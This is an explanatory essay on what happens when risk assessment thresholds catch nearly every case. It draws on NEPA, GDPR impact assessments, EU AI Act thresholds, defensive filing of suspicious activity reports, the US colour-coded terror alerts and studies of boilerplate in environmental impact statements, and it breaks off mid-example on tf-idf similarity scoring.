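# What happens when a risk assessment threshold is met by almost everything

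## How a risk assessment threshold works

A risk assessment threshold is a condition in a law or policy that determines when an activity requires a long written assessment or a stricter set of duties. Legislators use thresholds because some road repairs, customer databases and pieces of software can do serious damage, but nobody can study all of them in depth. The wording is usually broad. American environmental law uses "significant effect" as its threshold, and European data protection law uses "high risk". Newer rules for artificial intelligence base their thresholds on a system's purpose, the amount of computation used to train it, or what it can do.

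A risk assessment threshold works only if it separates risky cases from the rest. If nearly every case meets it, the long assessment becomes a routine step rather than a special measure for risky cases. Critics suspect that people then write assessments just to satisfy the rule, and that nobody uses them.

### Four steps

All of these regimes follow the same sequence. The first step is screening, a short check of the activity against the threshold. If the activity meets the threshold, the law requires a full assessment, which is a long document that somebody writes and somebody reviews. A decision may then follow to let the activity go ahead as planned, let it go ahead with changes, or stop it.

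Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will miss appointments. It first asks whether this use of health records is likely to put patients at high risk. If so, its staff write an assessment of what could go wrong and what they will do about it, and the hospital's data protection officer comments on the draft. The hospital may then launch the software, launch it with less data, or abandon it. The hospital carries out every step itself, which is common. The regimes differ mainly in how much they involve outsiders and what those outsiders can do.

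### Who screens, writes, reviews and decides

The oldest regime is the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), or NEPA, which in its July 2025 version covers decisions by federal agencies, including permits and funding for other people's projects. The agency screens its own decision. It must issue an environmental impact statement (EIS) if the action has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the human environment, while lesser actions get a lighter review. The agency either writes the EIS itself or supervises the project's sponsor in writing it and then evaluates it independently. The statute caps the text at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex actions, not counting citations and appendices. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 had averaged 661 pages without appendices, according to a government sample cited in Nally and Sharma's *NEPATEC1.0*.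 Other agencies and the public comment on the statement, and a court may examine it if somebody sues. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), an overview by Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, describes the law as "purely procedural", meaning that the agency must inform itself but may then approve the project even if the EIS forecasts serious damage.

Under Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, screens each planned use. If a high risk to people is likely, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting. *When do we need to do a DPIA*, guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, explains that both the likelihood and the severity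 of harm count. National authorities publish lists of uses that always need a DPIA, and gdpr-info.eu, a site with the regulation's text and short commentaries, advises controllers to do one in cases of doubt. The controller also writes the document and must take the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. Often no outsider reads the result. The controller must consult the regulator, under Article 36, only when a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards. The regulator can then forbid the processing, but it usually learns of a bad result only if the controller has judged its own safeguards insufficient.

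The EU AI Act sorts systems by category. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a car or a toy, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a list that includes uses in recruitment, education, credit and biometrics, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides whether the system meets the threshold, and an exemption covers some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, register the system and monitor it after sale. Providers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses, while independent bodies inspect many of the regulated products. A provider may not sell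 a high-risk system that fails the requirements, and national authorities can order one off the market. These duties do not apply yet because EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, face two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer counts the operations, notifies the European Commission, tests the model and documents its risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as give serious help in making a biological weapon. Companies set most capability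 thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The developer runs the tests, sometimes with outside help, decides whether to release the model, and publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

### Bad news and bad documents

"A bad result" can mean that a sound assessment predicts serious harm, or that the assessment is defective because it omits an important effect or relies on poor data. Under NEPA, only the second could lead a court to cancel an approval. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review* recounts that the Supreme Court repeated in 2025, in a case about a railway to carry oil out of Utah, that the statute does not "mandate particular results". The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) reports that courts regarded cancelling the approval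 as the "ordinary" remedy for a defective assessment.

Under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, a court that finds a flawed review can only send it back to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Challengers now have 150 days to sue, down from as many as six years. In an October memo against the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) warned that limiting courts this way would lead agencies to put "absolutely minimal effort" into reviews, because a poor one would no longer endanger the project.

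That is a prediction about incentives, and it is too early for evidence. Bookbinder also concedes that the change is smaller than it looks, because judges were already reluctant to cancel permits when they knew the agency would probably redo the document and reach the same decision. Still, Bookbinder describes a cause of poor assessments that is unrelated to how many projects meet the threshold, so any decline in the quality of EISs after 2026 could have more than one explanation.

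### The worry as a chain of three claims

The complaint about overused thresholds usually arrives as a single thought. It contains three claims, each supposed to follow from the one before:

1. Almost everything meets the threshold.
2. Therefore the assessments become boilerplate.
3. Therefore they stop reducing harm.

Each step in the argument can be wrong independently of the others. For example, the claim that almost everything meets the threshold may be false. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal agencies take more than 100,000 actions a year subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and historically 1% or less of them have needed an environmental impact statement (EIS). If EISs are full of recycled text, the reason cannot be that most federal actions require one.

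A threshold that almost everything meets encourages boilerplate but doesn't make it inevitable. A team that writes forty assessments a year has less time for each and more earlier ones to copy from. But the team also gains practice, and a regulator that sends back generic drafts can make copying more work than writing a new analysis. Boilerplate can also appear where few activities meet the threshold, because an agency that fears lawsuits has a good reason to reuse wording that held up in the last one.

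Boilerplate assessments can still be useful. If every environmental impact statement for a road contains the same paragraph forbidding noisy work at night, people near each site will sleep better, provided the builders obey it. The duty to assess can also reduce harm before anyone writes a word, because an organisation may drop a risky feature rather than defend it on paper, even if the eventual document is dull. And a project may go ahead unchanged despite a careful, specific assessment.

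The three claims therefore need different evidence. Counting cases can test the first. Testing the second requires comparing texts, ideally from periods or places where different shares of activity met the threshold. Testing the third requires finding out what people did and what they would have done without the assessment.

### "Almost everything" out of what?

The trigger rate is the share of a population, such as projects, data uses, AI systems or models, that meets the threshold. The rate is meaningless unless someone specifies the population.

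Under NEPA, the trigger rate for an EIS varies widely depending on which actions are counted. Out of every hundred actions subject to the law, about 95 or more have fallen into categories that agencies exclude from detailed study, about four have received a short environmental assessment, and one at most has required an EIS, for a trigger rate of about 1%. Counting only the actions for which an agency wrote an environmental assessment or an EIS raises the rate to as much as a fifth.

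Lawsuits show the same effect. Fewer than 1% of actions subject to NEPA have led to litigation, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a study by the research institute Resources for the Future, cited by Joule Post, found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed a full EIS were challenged in court. The overall rate therefore greatly understates the risk of a lawsuit for these projects.

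With AI models the gap can be even wider. In a hypothetical year, ten leading companies each release two flagship models, and 19 of the 20 exceed a compute threshold. Small firms, universities and hobbyists publish another 200,000 models that year, most of them minor variations on existing ones, and none comes near the threshold. The trigger rate is 95% among the leading companies' flagships and just under 0.01% among all models. People can therefore truthfully say that almost every model exceeds the threshold or that almost none does, depending on which models they count.

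Which population to use depends on the question. For the burden on small developers, it is all models or all developers. A regulator who wants the threshold to pick out the most dangerous flagships should look only at flagships, and a rate of 95% among them is a problem. The number of assessments matters as well as the rate, because reviewers have to read each report. An office may be able to manage nineteen long reports but not nineteen hundred.

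### Boilerplate, quality and effect

Boilerplate is text that writers reuse across assessments and that does not change when the risk changes. The second condition matters because much reuse is harmless or even sensible. Two wind farms on the same ridge have the same geology, so a second team gains nothing by describing it again. The GDPR lets a controller cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks in a single assessment. NEPA has a comparable practice called tiering, in which an agency studies a whole programme once, and later reviews refer back to that study and concentrate on what is particular to each site. Repetition becomes boilerplate when the second wind farm stands on a bird migration route, the first does not, and both assessments contain the same paragraph on birds. Software that measures overlap between documents can find the identical paragraphs, but somebody who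 knows the sites has to judge whether they should have differed.

Assessment quality is how fully a document meets the requirements of its governing law or a review checklist, as graded by outside readers. A grader might check whether an EIS considers a reasonable range of alternatives, or whether a DPIA describes the safeguards against each risk it names. Boilerplate and quality are related but separate, because copied text can satisfy a checklist, particularly one that covers only whether a topic appears, while an original document can fail by omitting a required part.

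Neither is the same as an effect on decisions, which is the difference between what people did and what they would have done with no assessment to write. Under NEPA, for example, an agency can produce an excellent EIS, read it carefully and still approve exactly the project it had in mind at the start. However, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the law, points to "many instances" in which the process affected agencies' decisions by bringing out information about a project's design and its alternatives. These instances show that the effect exists but not how common it is, and the documents themselves are a poor guide to its size. If engineers moved a road away from a wetland early on because they knew an EIS was coming, the final statement may report only a modest impact and no changes to the project.

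## Why thresholds catch more and more, and what meeting one then tells a reviewer

A trigger rate can rise even if nothing becomes more dangerous. Regulators may word a threshold vaguely and then advise people to do an assessment whenever they are unsure if they meet it. The law may punish people for failing to report a risk but never for reporting one needlessly. Or legislators may set the threshold at a fixed number, and ordinary growth then pushes more activities over it.

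As a larger share of cases meets the threshold, a reviewer learns less from knowing that a case met it. How much harm this does depends on what the reviewer can still learn by reading the file.

### Vague wording and the advice to play safe

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is "likely to result in a high risk", and gives three examples: automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Organisations whose processing fits none of these examples have to interpret the phrase themselves. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection regulators, tried to make this easier by setting out nine criteria for recognising high risk in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact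 Assessment (DPIA)* (2017).

An office attendance system is an ordinary example of how these thresholds apply. A company with 300 employees replaces its paper sign-in sheet with door badges. The software records when each person arrives and leaves, and the payroll office uses the records to check hours. A year later the company swaps the badges for a fingerprint reader and adds a monthly punctuality score for each employee.

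| Criterion | Badge log | Fingerprints and a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring, for example of work performance or reliability | No | Yes |
| 2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No | Only if the software docks pay by itself |
| 3. Systematic monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Sensitive or highly personal data | No | Yes |
| 5. Large scale | Arguable | Arguable |
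| 6. Matching or combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Probably not | Probably not |
| 7. Vulnerable people, who may include employees | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Innovative technology | No | Arguable |
| 9. Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | No | No |

The Working Party considers that a use meeting two criteria requires a DPIA in most cases. Sometimes one criterion is enough, and when it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working Party recommends doing one. The badge log already meets two criteria. A third, "large scale", is arguable. The log covers only 300 people, but they are the company's entire workforce and the recording never stops, and the Working Party counts both proportion and duration.

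The seventh criterion is a large part of why so many systems meet the threshold. The Working Party includes employees under it because they can't easily refuse what an employer does with their data. That's a fair point, but it means that nearly any system holding staff data already meets one criterion and needs only one more.

Meeting two criteria doesn't always mean a DPIA is needed. A doctor in individual practice meets two by holding sensitive data about vulnerable people, yet the Working Party lists the doctor among those who probably need no DPIA. It says the same of an online magazine's mailing list and of a website that shows adverts for vintage car parts based on what visitors have viewed. Our company could also decide that its badge log poses no high risk, but it would then have to write down its reasons and record the views of its data protection officer, so skipping the DPIA creates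 paperwork too. If the regulator disagreed, the company could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could face the same fine for doing a DPIA badly, but not for doing one unnecessarily.

The advice also became stricter as others passed it on. The Working Party wrote that in most cases a company "can consider" that meeting two criteria calls for a DPIA. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments* says that meeting two criteria "will require" one, although organisations may document a reason for an exception. According to gdpr-info.eu, a DPIA is "always required" if several criteria apply. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party Publishes Final Guidelines*, tells businesses in doubt to "always err on the side of caution". Advisers have little reason to resist this, because a client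 is more likely to blame them for a missing DPIA than for an unnecessary one.

The Irish guide has a tenth criterion, transfers of data outside the EU, which the Working Party left out of its final version. An Irish company that stores its records with an American cloud provider may therefore meet one criterion regardless of what the records contain.

Counting criteria is also easier than measuring risk. In the doctoral law thesis *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment*, Nwankwo (2021) found that most regulators' guidelines on DPIAs offer no clear and systematic way to evaluate how likely or severe a harm is. A manager can quickly check whether a project meets two criteria, but has no agreed scale for showing that the risk is low anyway.

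None of this shows how many DPIAs organisations carry out. Outsiders often never see a DPIA, so the person who runs short of time to read them will usually be the company's own data protection officer.

### Penalties that fall only on silence

Banks in the United States face a more lopsided choice, because the government fines them for missing a launderer but not for reporting an honest customer, as one bank did when it reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. They must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect, for example, that a customer is laundering money or dodging another reporting rule. A SAR is far shorter than an impact assessment, but it also has a threshold, which is suspicion. The government left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that criminals could not learn the rule and work around it.

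The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what banks do under such a rule. The model follows a single transfer of money:

1. The transfer is either laundering or legitimate, and nobody knows which.
2. The bank can pay to monitor it. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than wrong but never certain.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it staff time.
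4. The government sees whether a report has arrived but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If investigators prove laundering and the bank kept silent, the government fines the bank.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and honest transfers. The bank then gets a high signal for 90 laundering transfers and for 90 of the 900 honest ones, so half of the high-signal transfers are laundering. Of the 820 transfers with a low signal, only 10 are laundering, or about 1.2%.

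If the bank reports only the 180 high-signal transfers, the government can concentrate on those. In the model, the government's optimal effort on a transfer is proportional to the chance that it involves laundering, so suppose the government uncovers the truth about 82% of reported transfers and 2% of unreported ones. It then catches 74 of the 100 launderers.

Now take a transfer with a low signal. The bank thinks it is almost certainly honest, and a report would cost, say, $60. Silence has an expected cost as well:

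chance of laundering × chance that investigators discover it × fine = 1.2% × 2% × fine

With a fine of $100,000 this comes to about $24, so the bank doesn't report the transfer. With a fine of $1 million it comes to about $244, so the bank reports the transfer even though it believes the transfer is harmless. Once the fine exceeds roughly $246,000, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers.

The reports then give the government no information, so it can do no better than spread its effort evenly. With the same costs and benefits as before, its best level of effort uncovers the truth about 16% of transfers, and it catches 16 launderers instead of 74. It would have caught the same 16 with no reporting system, and the banks would have saved the expense of reporting.

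Very small fines also fail, because the bank finds it cheaper to pay the occasional fine than to monitor. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, the fine has to be at least about $11,600. Any fine from there to $246,000 is optimal in this example. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first go up and later fall back to where they began. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue shrinks once tax rates get too high.

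Counterintuitively, the model implies that fines on banks should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will already be investigating more, which raises the expected fine for a bank that doesn't report, even if the law stays the same. In the example, if investigators checked 4% of unreported transfers instead of 2%, the highest safe fine would drop by half. The model also implies that if a report cost less than about $1.40, no single fine could make the bank monitor transfers without also making it report all of them. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report, perhaps with the proceeds returned to the industry, and warns that technology is likely to make reports cheaper. Software that drafts impact assessments in minutes would similarly reduce the effort that discourages unnecessary assessments.

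Reports in the model lose all their information only because the government cannot see the bank's signal. A real suspicious activity report describes what happened, and an environmental impact statement runs to hundreds of pages. Writers who could say plainly which cases worried them would preserve most of the information, however many reports arrived. But a bank that files out of fear has little incentive to add that it considers the customer innocent.

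#### What happened to the reports

Takáts compared the model with American data. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But prosecutions in which laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined. Treasury officials complained in 2005 of "defensive filing", in which banks reported activity whether or not it looked suspicious. These facts fit the model, but they can't establish that surplus reports caused the decline in prosecutions, because there are only a few annual figures and the period includes the attacks of September 2001.

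In Italy, however, inspections by the authorities led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, which used confidential supervisory data to compare banks before and after inspections. The result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps up to a point. A rise in the number of reports therefore does not by itself show that banks are reporting too much to be useful.

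Banks and other financial firms in the United States filed fewer than 700,000 SARs in 2004. They filed 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. FinCEN's fines for neglected SAR duties totaled $35 million in 2004, and its civil penalties exceeded $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

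Only a small share of these reports relates to any given investigator's work. Five FBI programmes, covering matters from terrorism to public corruption, matched their subjects to about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's filings. Other agencies also use the reports, so the share useful to somebody must be higher.

How investigators use bank reports matters more. IRS criminal investigators found at least one bank report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, but only 11.7% of their cases had started from such a report. Takáts assumes that the government reads reports to choose whom to investigate. In most IRS cases, investigators had apparently chosen the suspect on other grounds and used the reports as evidence. Surplus reports do less damage in such cases, because an investigator who searches a database for one name doesn't have to read the reports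 on anyone else.

US regulators have nonetheless started to make it safer for banks not to file reports. In joint October guidance with four banking regulators, FinCEN (2025) told banks that they need not file a SAR merely because a cash transaction is close to the $10,000 limit that triggers a separate compulsory report. Banks also don't have to document a decision not to file, whereas a European company that meets the criteria for a DPIA but skips it should document that decision. The guidance also says banks need not review each customer again after a report to see whether the activity has continued. That practice began with a suggestion in 2000 that banks report continuing activity every 90 days, which people gradually came to treat as a requirement.

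In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform that would rewrite the rules for banks' programmes against money laundering. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads it as a signal that regulators should pursue significant or systemic failures and worry less about minor technical ones. That would lower the expected fine for an honest miss, as Takáts recommended. The reform was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

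### A fixed number in a growing field

A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation than "suspicious" or "high risk", but its effect can change as conditions do. American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 since the early 1970s, and consumer prices have risen more than sevenfold since then. That sum bought two new family cars in 1972 but buys only an old one now. The rule therefore covers transactions worth much less in real terms than it once did, though nobody decided to widen it.

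In principle, officials can fix this by raising the threshold. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department was considering higher thresholds for cash reports and SARs, and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). It took half a century to get this far, which suggests that such figures are rarely revisited.

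A fixed threshold does not always catch many more cases over time, however. Cash reports rose by only about 4% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, to 21.5 million, while SARs, which depend mostly on judgement, rose by about 12%. People probably make fewer large payments in cash now, which offsets some of the effect of inflation. How the trigger rate changes depends on how fast the measured quantity grows, and the computation used to train AI models has grown far faster than prices.

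### One thousand projects

Whatever pushes the rate up, the effect on reviewers can be calculated. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 projects a year, of which 50 are dangerous, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Its reviewers have 2,800 hours. The agency can choose between a strict threshold, which catches 45 of the dangerous projects and 95 others, and a broad one, which catches all 50 and 900 others.

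| | Strict threshold | Broad threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Projects caught | 140 | 950 |
| Dangerous projects caught | 45 | 50 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 5 | 0 |
| Share of caught projects that are dangerous | 32% | 5% |
| Review time per file | 20 hours | about 3 hours |

A project that meets the strict threshold has roughly a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, which is a good reason for a reviewer to read the file carefully. Under the broad threshold the chance is about one in twenty, the same as before any screening.

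Information theory offers a way to say how much the label "met the threshold" is worth. Its unit is the bit, the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Surprising answers are worth more. Learning that something with probability p is true gives you log₂(1/p) bits, so the news that a project is dangerous, with a probability of 1 in 20, is worth log₂(20) = 4.32 bits. The news that it is safe is worth only 0.074 bits, because you expected it. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average:

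0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.286 bits

This average is called entropy, and it measures how uncertain the reviewer is about a project before seeing the label. The mutual information between label and danger is the average amount by which the label reduces that uncertainty:

mutual information = entropy before seeing the label − average entropy after seeing it

With the strict threshold, 14% of projects carry the label, and 32.1% of those are dangerous. The same calculation as before gives them an entropy of 0.906 bits. The other 86% do not carry it. Only 5 of those 860 projects are dangerous, and their entropy is 0.052 bits. So:

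0.286 − (0.14 × 0.906 + 0.86 × 0.052) = 0.115 bits

The reviewer is more uncertain about a project that carries the label than about a random one, because a useful warning turns near-certainty that a project is safe into real doubt. The gain comes from the 860 projects that the reviewer can now almost ignore.

With the broad threshold, 95% of projects carry the label and 5.26% of those are dangerous, for an entropy of 0.2975 bits. The remaining 50 projects are all safe, so no uncertainty about them is left:

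0.2864 − (0.95 × 0.2975 + 0.05 × 0) = 0.004 bits

The strict label removes about 40% of the reviewer's initial uncertainty. The broad label removes little more than 1%, nearly all of it by clearing 50 projects that were probably safe anyway. A threshold that caught all 1,000 projects would remove none, and the same is true of the reports from Takáts's bank when it reports every transfer.

### What the broad threshold has in its favour

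Mutual information does not measure how much harm a mistake causes. The strict threshold lets five dangerous projects through without a full assessment, and if one of them is a dam that later fails, the reviewers' time saved will not make up for the harm. The broad threshold misses no dangerous projects, and it gives 950 teams, rather than 140, a reason to fix problems early.

A defender of the broad threshold can add that the label was never supposed to sort projects on its own. The full assessment is there to separate the 50 dangerous projects from the 900 harmless ones, and it can still do so after the label has lost its meaning, if someone reads it.

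The strict threshold gives 45 dangerous projects a 20-hour reading, and the broad one gives 50 dangerous projects a 3-hour reading. Reviewers will find more dangers under the broad threshold only if the short reading succeeds more than nine-tenths as often as the long one (45 ÷ 50). This is plausible for a missing safety valve, which a checklist would reveal, but much less plausible for an error buried in a groundwater model.

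Reviewers don't have to divide their time evenly, though. They could skim each of the 950 files for an hour and spend the remaining 1,850 hours on the 92 most worrying ones, at 20 hours each. If those 92 include all 50 dangerous projects, the broad threshold is better than the strict one, because the agency misses no dangerous projects and still reads their files just as thoroughly.

But the skim works only if dangerous files look different from harmless ones. If every team has pasted in the same reassuring paragraphs, choosing 92 files after an hour's reading is no better than choosing them at random, which would find about five of the 50 dangerous projects. A broad threshold can therefore be the better choice or nearly useless, depending on what people write in the files and how reviewers go through them.

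### A warning stuck on yellow

A scale with several levels can lose its meaning too. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the risk of terrorism at five levels: green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe.

The national level began at yellow and never went below it. Officials raised it to orange five times in 2002 and 2003 and lowered it to yellow each time. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Air travel then stayed at orange until the government abolished the system in 2011. Officials regularly used only two of the five colours, and in those last years passengers at American airports learned nothing from hearing that the level was orange,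 because it had been orange on their previous trip.

The reasons are similar to those that push up a trigger rate. The definitions were vague, with yellow meaning a "significant risk" of attack and orange a "high" one. Officials also had an incentive not to lower the level, because anyone who lowered it to blue shortly before an attack would have had a lot to explain, while leaving it at yellow carried no penalty.

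In 2009 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, asked a bipartisan panel to review the system. The panel found that the public had little confidence in the colours, and that warnings needed to be more specific about the threat and about what people should do. In January 2011 Napolitano announced the end of the scale. Under its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, an alert describes a particular threat in as much detail as secrecy allows, recommends precautions and expires on a stated date unless officials renew it. Officials now have to justify keeping a warning in force, which reverses the old incentive.

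The new system had the opposite problem. Officials reserved alerts for specific and credible threats, and by December 2015 they had not issued any. So the department added a milder category, the bulletin, for general trends that did not qualify for an alert.

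## Recycled text in environmental impact statements

Agencies publish their environmental impact statements, and software can compare thousands of pages at once, so researchers can check whether statements for dangerous projects are worded differently from those for safe ones. Two studies, which share an author, have measured how much text these assessments have in common. One is fairly reassuring about the agencies and the other is not, though their findings conflict less than they seem to.

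### Why writers reuse text

The simplest reason for reusing text is the amount of writing. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 2020) reported that only 27% of final statements were 300 pages or shorter. Biologists, engineers and archaeologists have to produce such a document together, and a template gives each of them a place for their part. In the conference paper *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019) cite research suggesting that standard blocks of text free staff for other tasks. They also cite research suggesting that such blocks make a document harder to follow for the public, who are among the intended readers of an EIS.

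Fear of lawsuits also gives agencies a reason to reuse wording that has already survived one. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions led to a lawsuit, but EISs attract far more than their share of suits.

Copying is a doubtful defence, however, because courts have repeatedly condemned boilerplate in EISs, as Ulibarri and colleagues note. Ruple and Race also found that the longer an agency spent preparing an EIS, the less likely opponents were to challenge it in court, even though controversial projects presumably take longer to study and attract more opponents. The correlation doesn't prove that longer preparation prevents lawsuits, but it suggests that an agency that rushes an EIS may later lose the time it saved to litigation.

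Consultants also carry text from one EIS to another. Agencies often hire private firms to help write an EIS, and a firm that has just finished a chapter on one pipeline can use it as a draft for the next.

Agencies may also imitate each other. Sociologists use the term "institutional isomorphism" for the tendency of organisations under similar pressures to become more alike, partly because copying an accepted model is safer than inventing one. For example, an agency that has never had to write about wind turbines and bats can borrow the structure of a chapter that nobody objected to elsewhere.

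### Where shared text turns up

The conference paper grew into a larger study, published as a journal article. In *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022) searched for shared text in 1,015 statements that 22 agencies published between 2013 and 2020.

A single similarity score for two whole documents would be little use for finding recycled text. Two 600-page statements might share only one page on noise, which would barely change the score. *Recovering Lexically and Semantically Reused Texts* (MacLaughlin, Xu and Smith, 2021) explains that most documents draw on more than one source, so a program has to look for similar passages inside otherwise unrelated texts.

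Scott and colleagues used a technique called local document alignment, which can find a copied passage even if somebody has changed a few words. A simple version awards two points for each matching word and takes away one for each word that differs or is missing. Take these two sentences:

- Noise from construction would be temporary and limited to daytime hours.
- Noise from pile driving would be temporary and limited to daytime hours.

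Ten matching words give 20 points. Replacing "construction" with "pile" subtracts one point and the extra word "driving" subtracts another, which leaves 18. If the sentences that follow have nothing in common, each further word lowers the score, so the program ends the match there. It records the passage as shared whatever surrounds it in either document.

Scott and colleagues then analysed the matches using a latent order logistic model, which is designed for links in a network, and beta regression, which is designed for proportions. They found that agencies mostly reused text where the subject gave them a clear reason to, or where two statements shared authors or consulting firms. Reuse also depended on how narrow an agency's range of projects was. The researchers concluded that agencies "largely do not engage in pro forma compliance efforts", meaning that officials do not generally fill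 pages just to satisfy the law.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the complaint, that officials paste in whatever text is at hand. If they did, the statements for an airfield in Alaska and a highway in Florida would share text about as often as those for two neighbouring timber sales.

Shared authorship is harder to interpret. A consultant who knows desert tortoises well will describe them in similar terms each time, but so will one who pastes in an old paragraph without checking whether the new site has any tortoises. The study's predictors cover who wrote a statement, where the project was and what kind of project it was, but not how dangerous it was, so they can't show whether similar text reflects expertise or careless copying.

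The sample also omits the most complete form of reuse, in which one agency adopts another's finished statement instead of writing its own. According to the description of the study's data, *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020* (2021), the researchers excluded these cases. That was sensible, since a few such pairs would have dominated the results, but it means the findings apply only to copied passages, not to whole adopted statements.

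In September 2026 an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval of the first data centre on federal land, as Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reported. Officials had relied on an existing review of a solar power plant, and the board thought environmental groups were likely to show that this violated NEPA. Such a review may describe the desert's soil and plants well, but its writers had no reason to consider how much electricity and cooling a data centre needs.

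### Comparing the wording with the danger

The smaller study, *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021), did measure danger. It examined 46 of the largest onshore gas pipelines in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which decides whether companies may build pipelines between states, approved all of them between 1997 and 2019. Nearly all are at least 100 miles long, and the main pipe is at least 24 inches across. FERC prepared a full EIS for 38 of them and a shorter environmental assessment for the other eight.

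Big pipelines suit this kind of comparison because companies build them in much the same way, so most of the difference in landslide risk comes from the land they cross. The risk is serious. Within six months of opening in 2018, a section of the Leach XPress pipeline, which is in the sample, ruptured and exploded in West Virginia after the ground moved.

Hileman and colleagues measured risk as the miles of pipeline on ground with a high landslide rating. The rating means more than 15% of the mapped area has slid or is susceptible to sliding. Half the pipelines crossed no such ground, 14 crossed up to 36 miles of it, and nine crossed between 54.5 and about 225 miles.

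The researchers took the section on geological hazards from each assessment and kept only the sentences about landslides and unstable slopes. Two assessments had no such sentences in that section. The researchers gave a similarity score to each of the 946 possible pairs of the remaining 44 assessments.

#### How the similarity score works

The score starts by giving each word a weight, called tf-idf, which stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The weight is high when a word occurs often in one document and rarely in the others:

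weight = times the word occurs in the document × ln(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

Suppose there are only four assessments, each with a single sentence about landslides:

- A: Landslide risk along the route is low.
- B: Landslide risk along the route is high.
- C: Debris from a landslide buried the road.
- D: Rain on clay soil caused a landslide.

The researchers removed very common words such as "the", and also proper nouns, because the name of a pipeline would make its assessment look distinctive for no good reason. For the words left in A and B, the weights are:

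| Word | Assessments containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| landslide | 4 | ln(4 ÷ 4) = 0 |
| risk | 2 | ln(4 ÷ 2) = 0.69 |
| route | 2 | ln(4 ÷ 2) = 0.69 |
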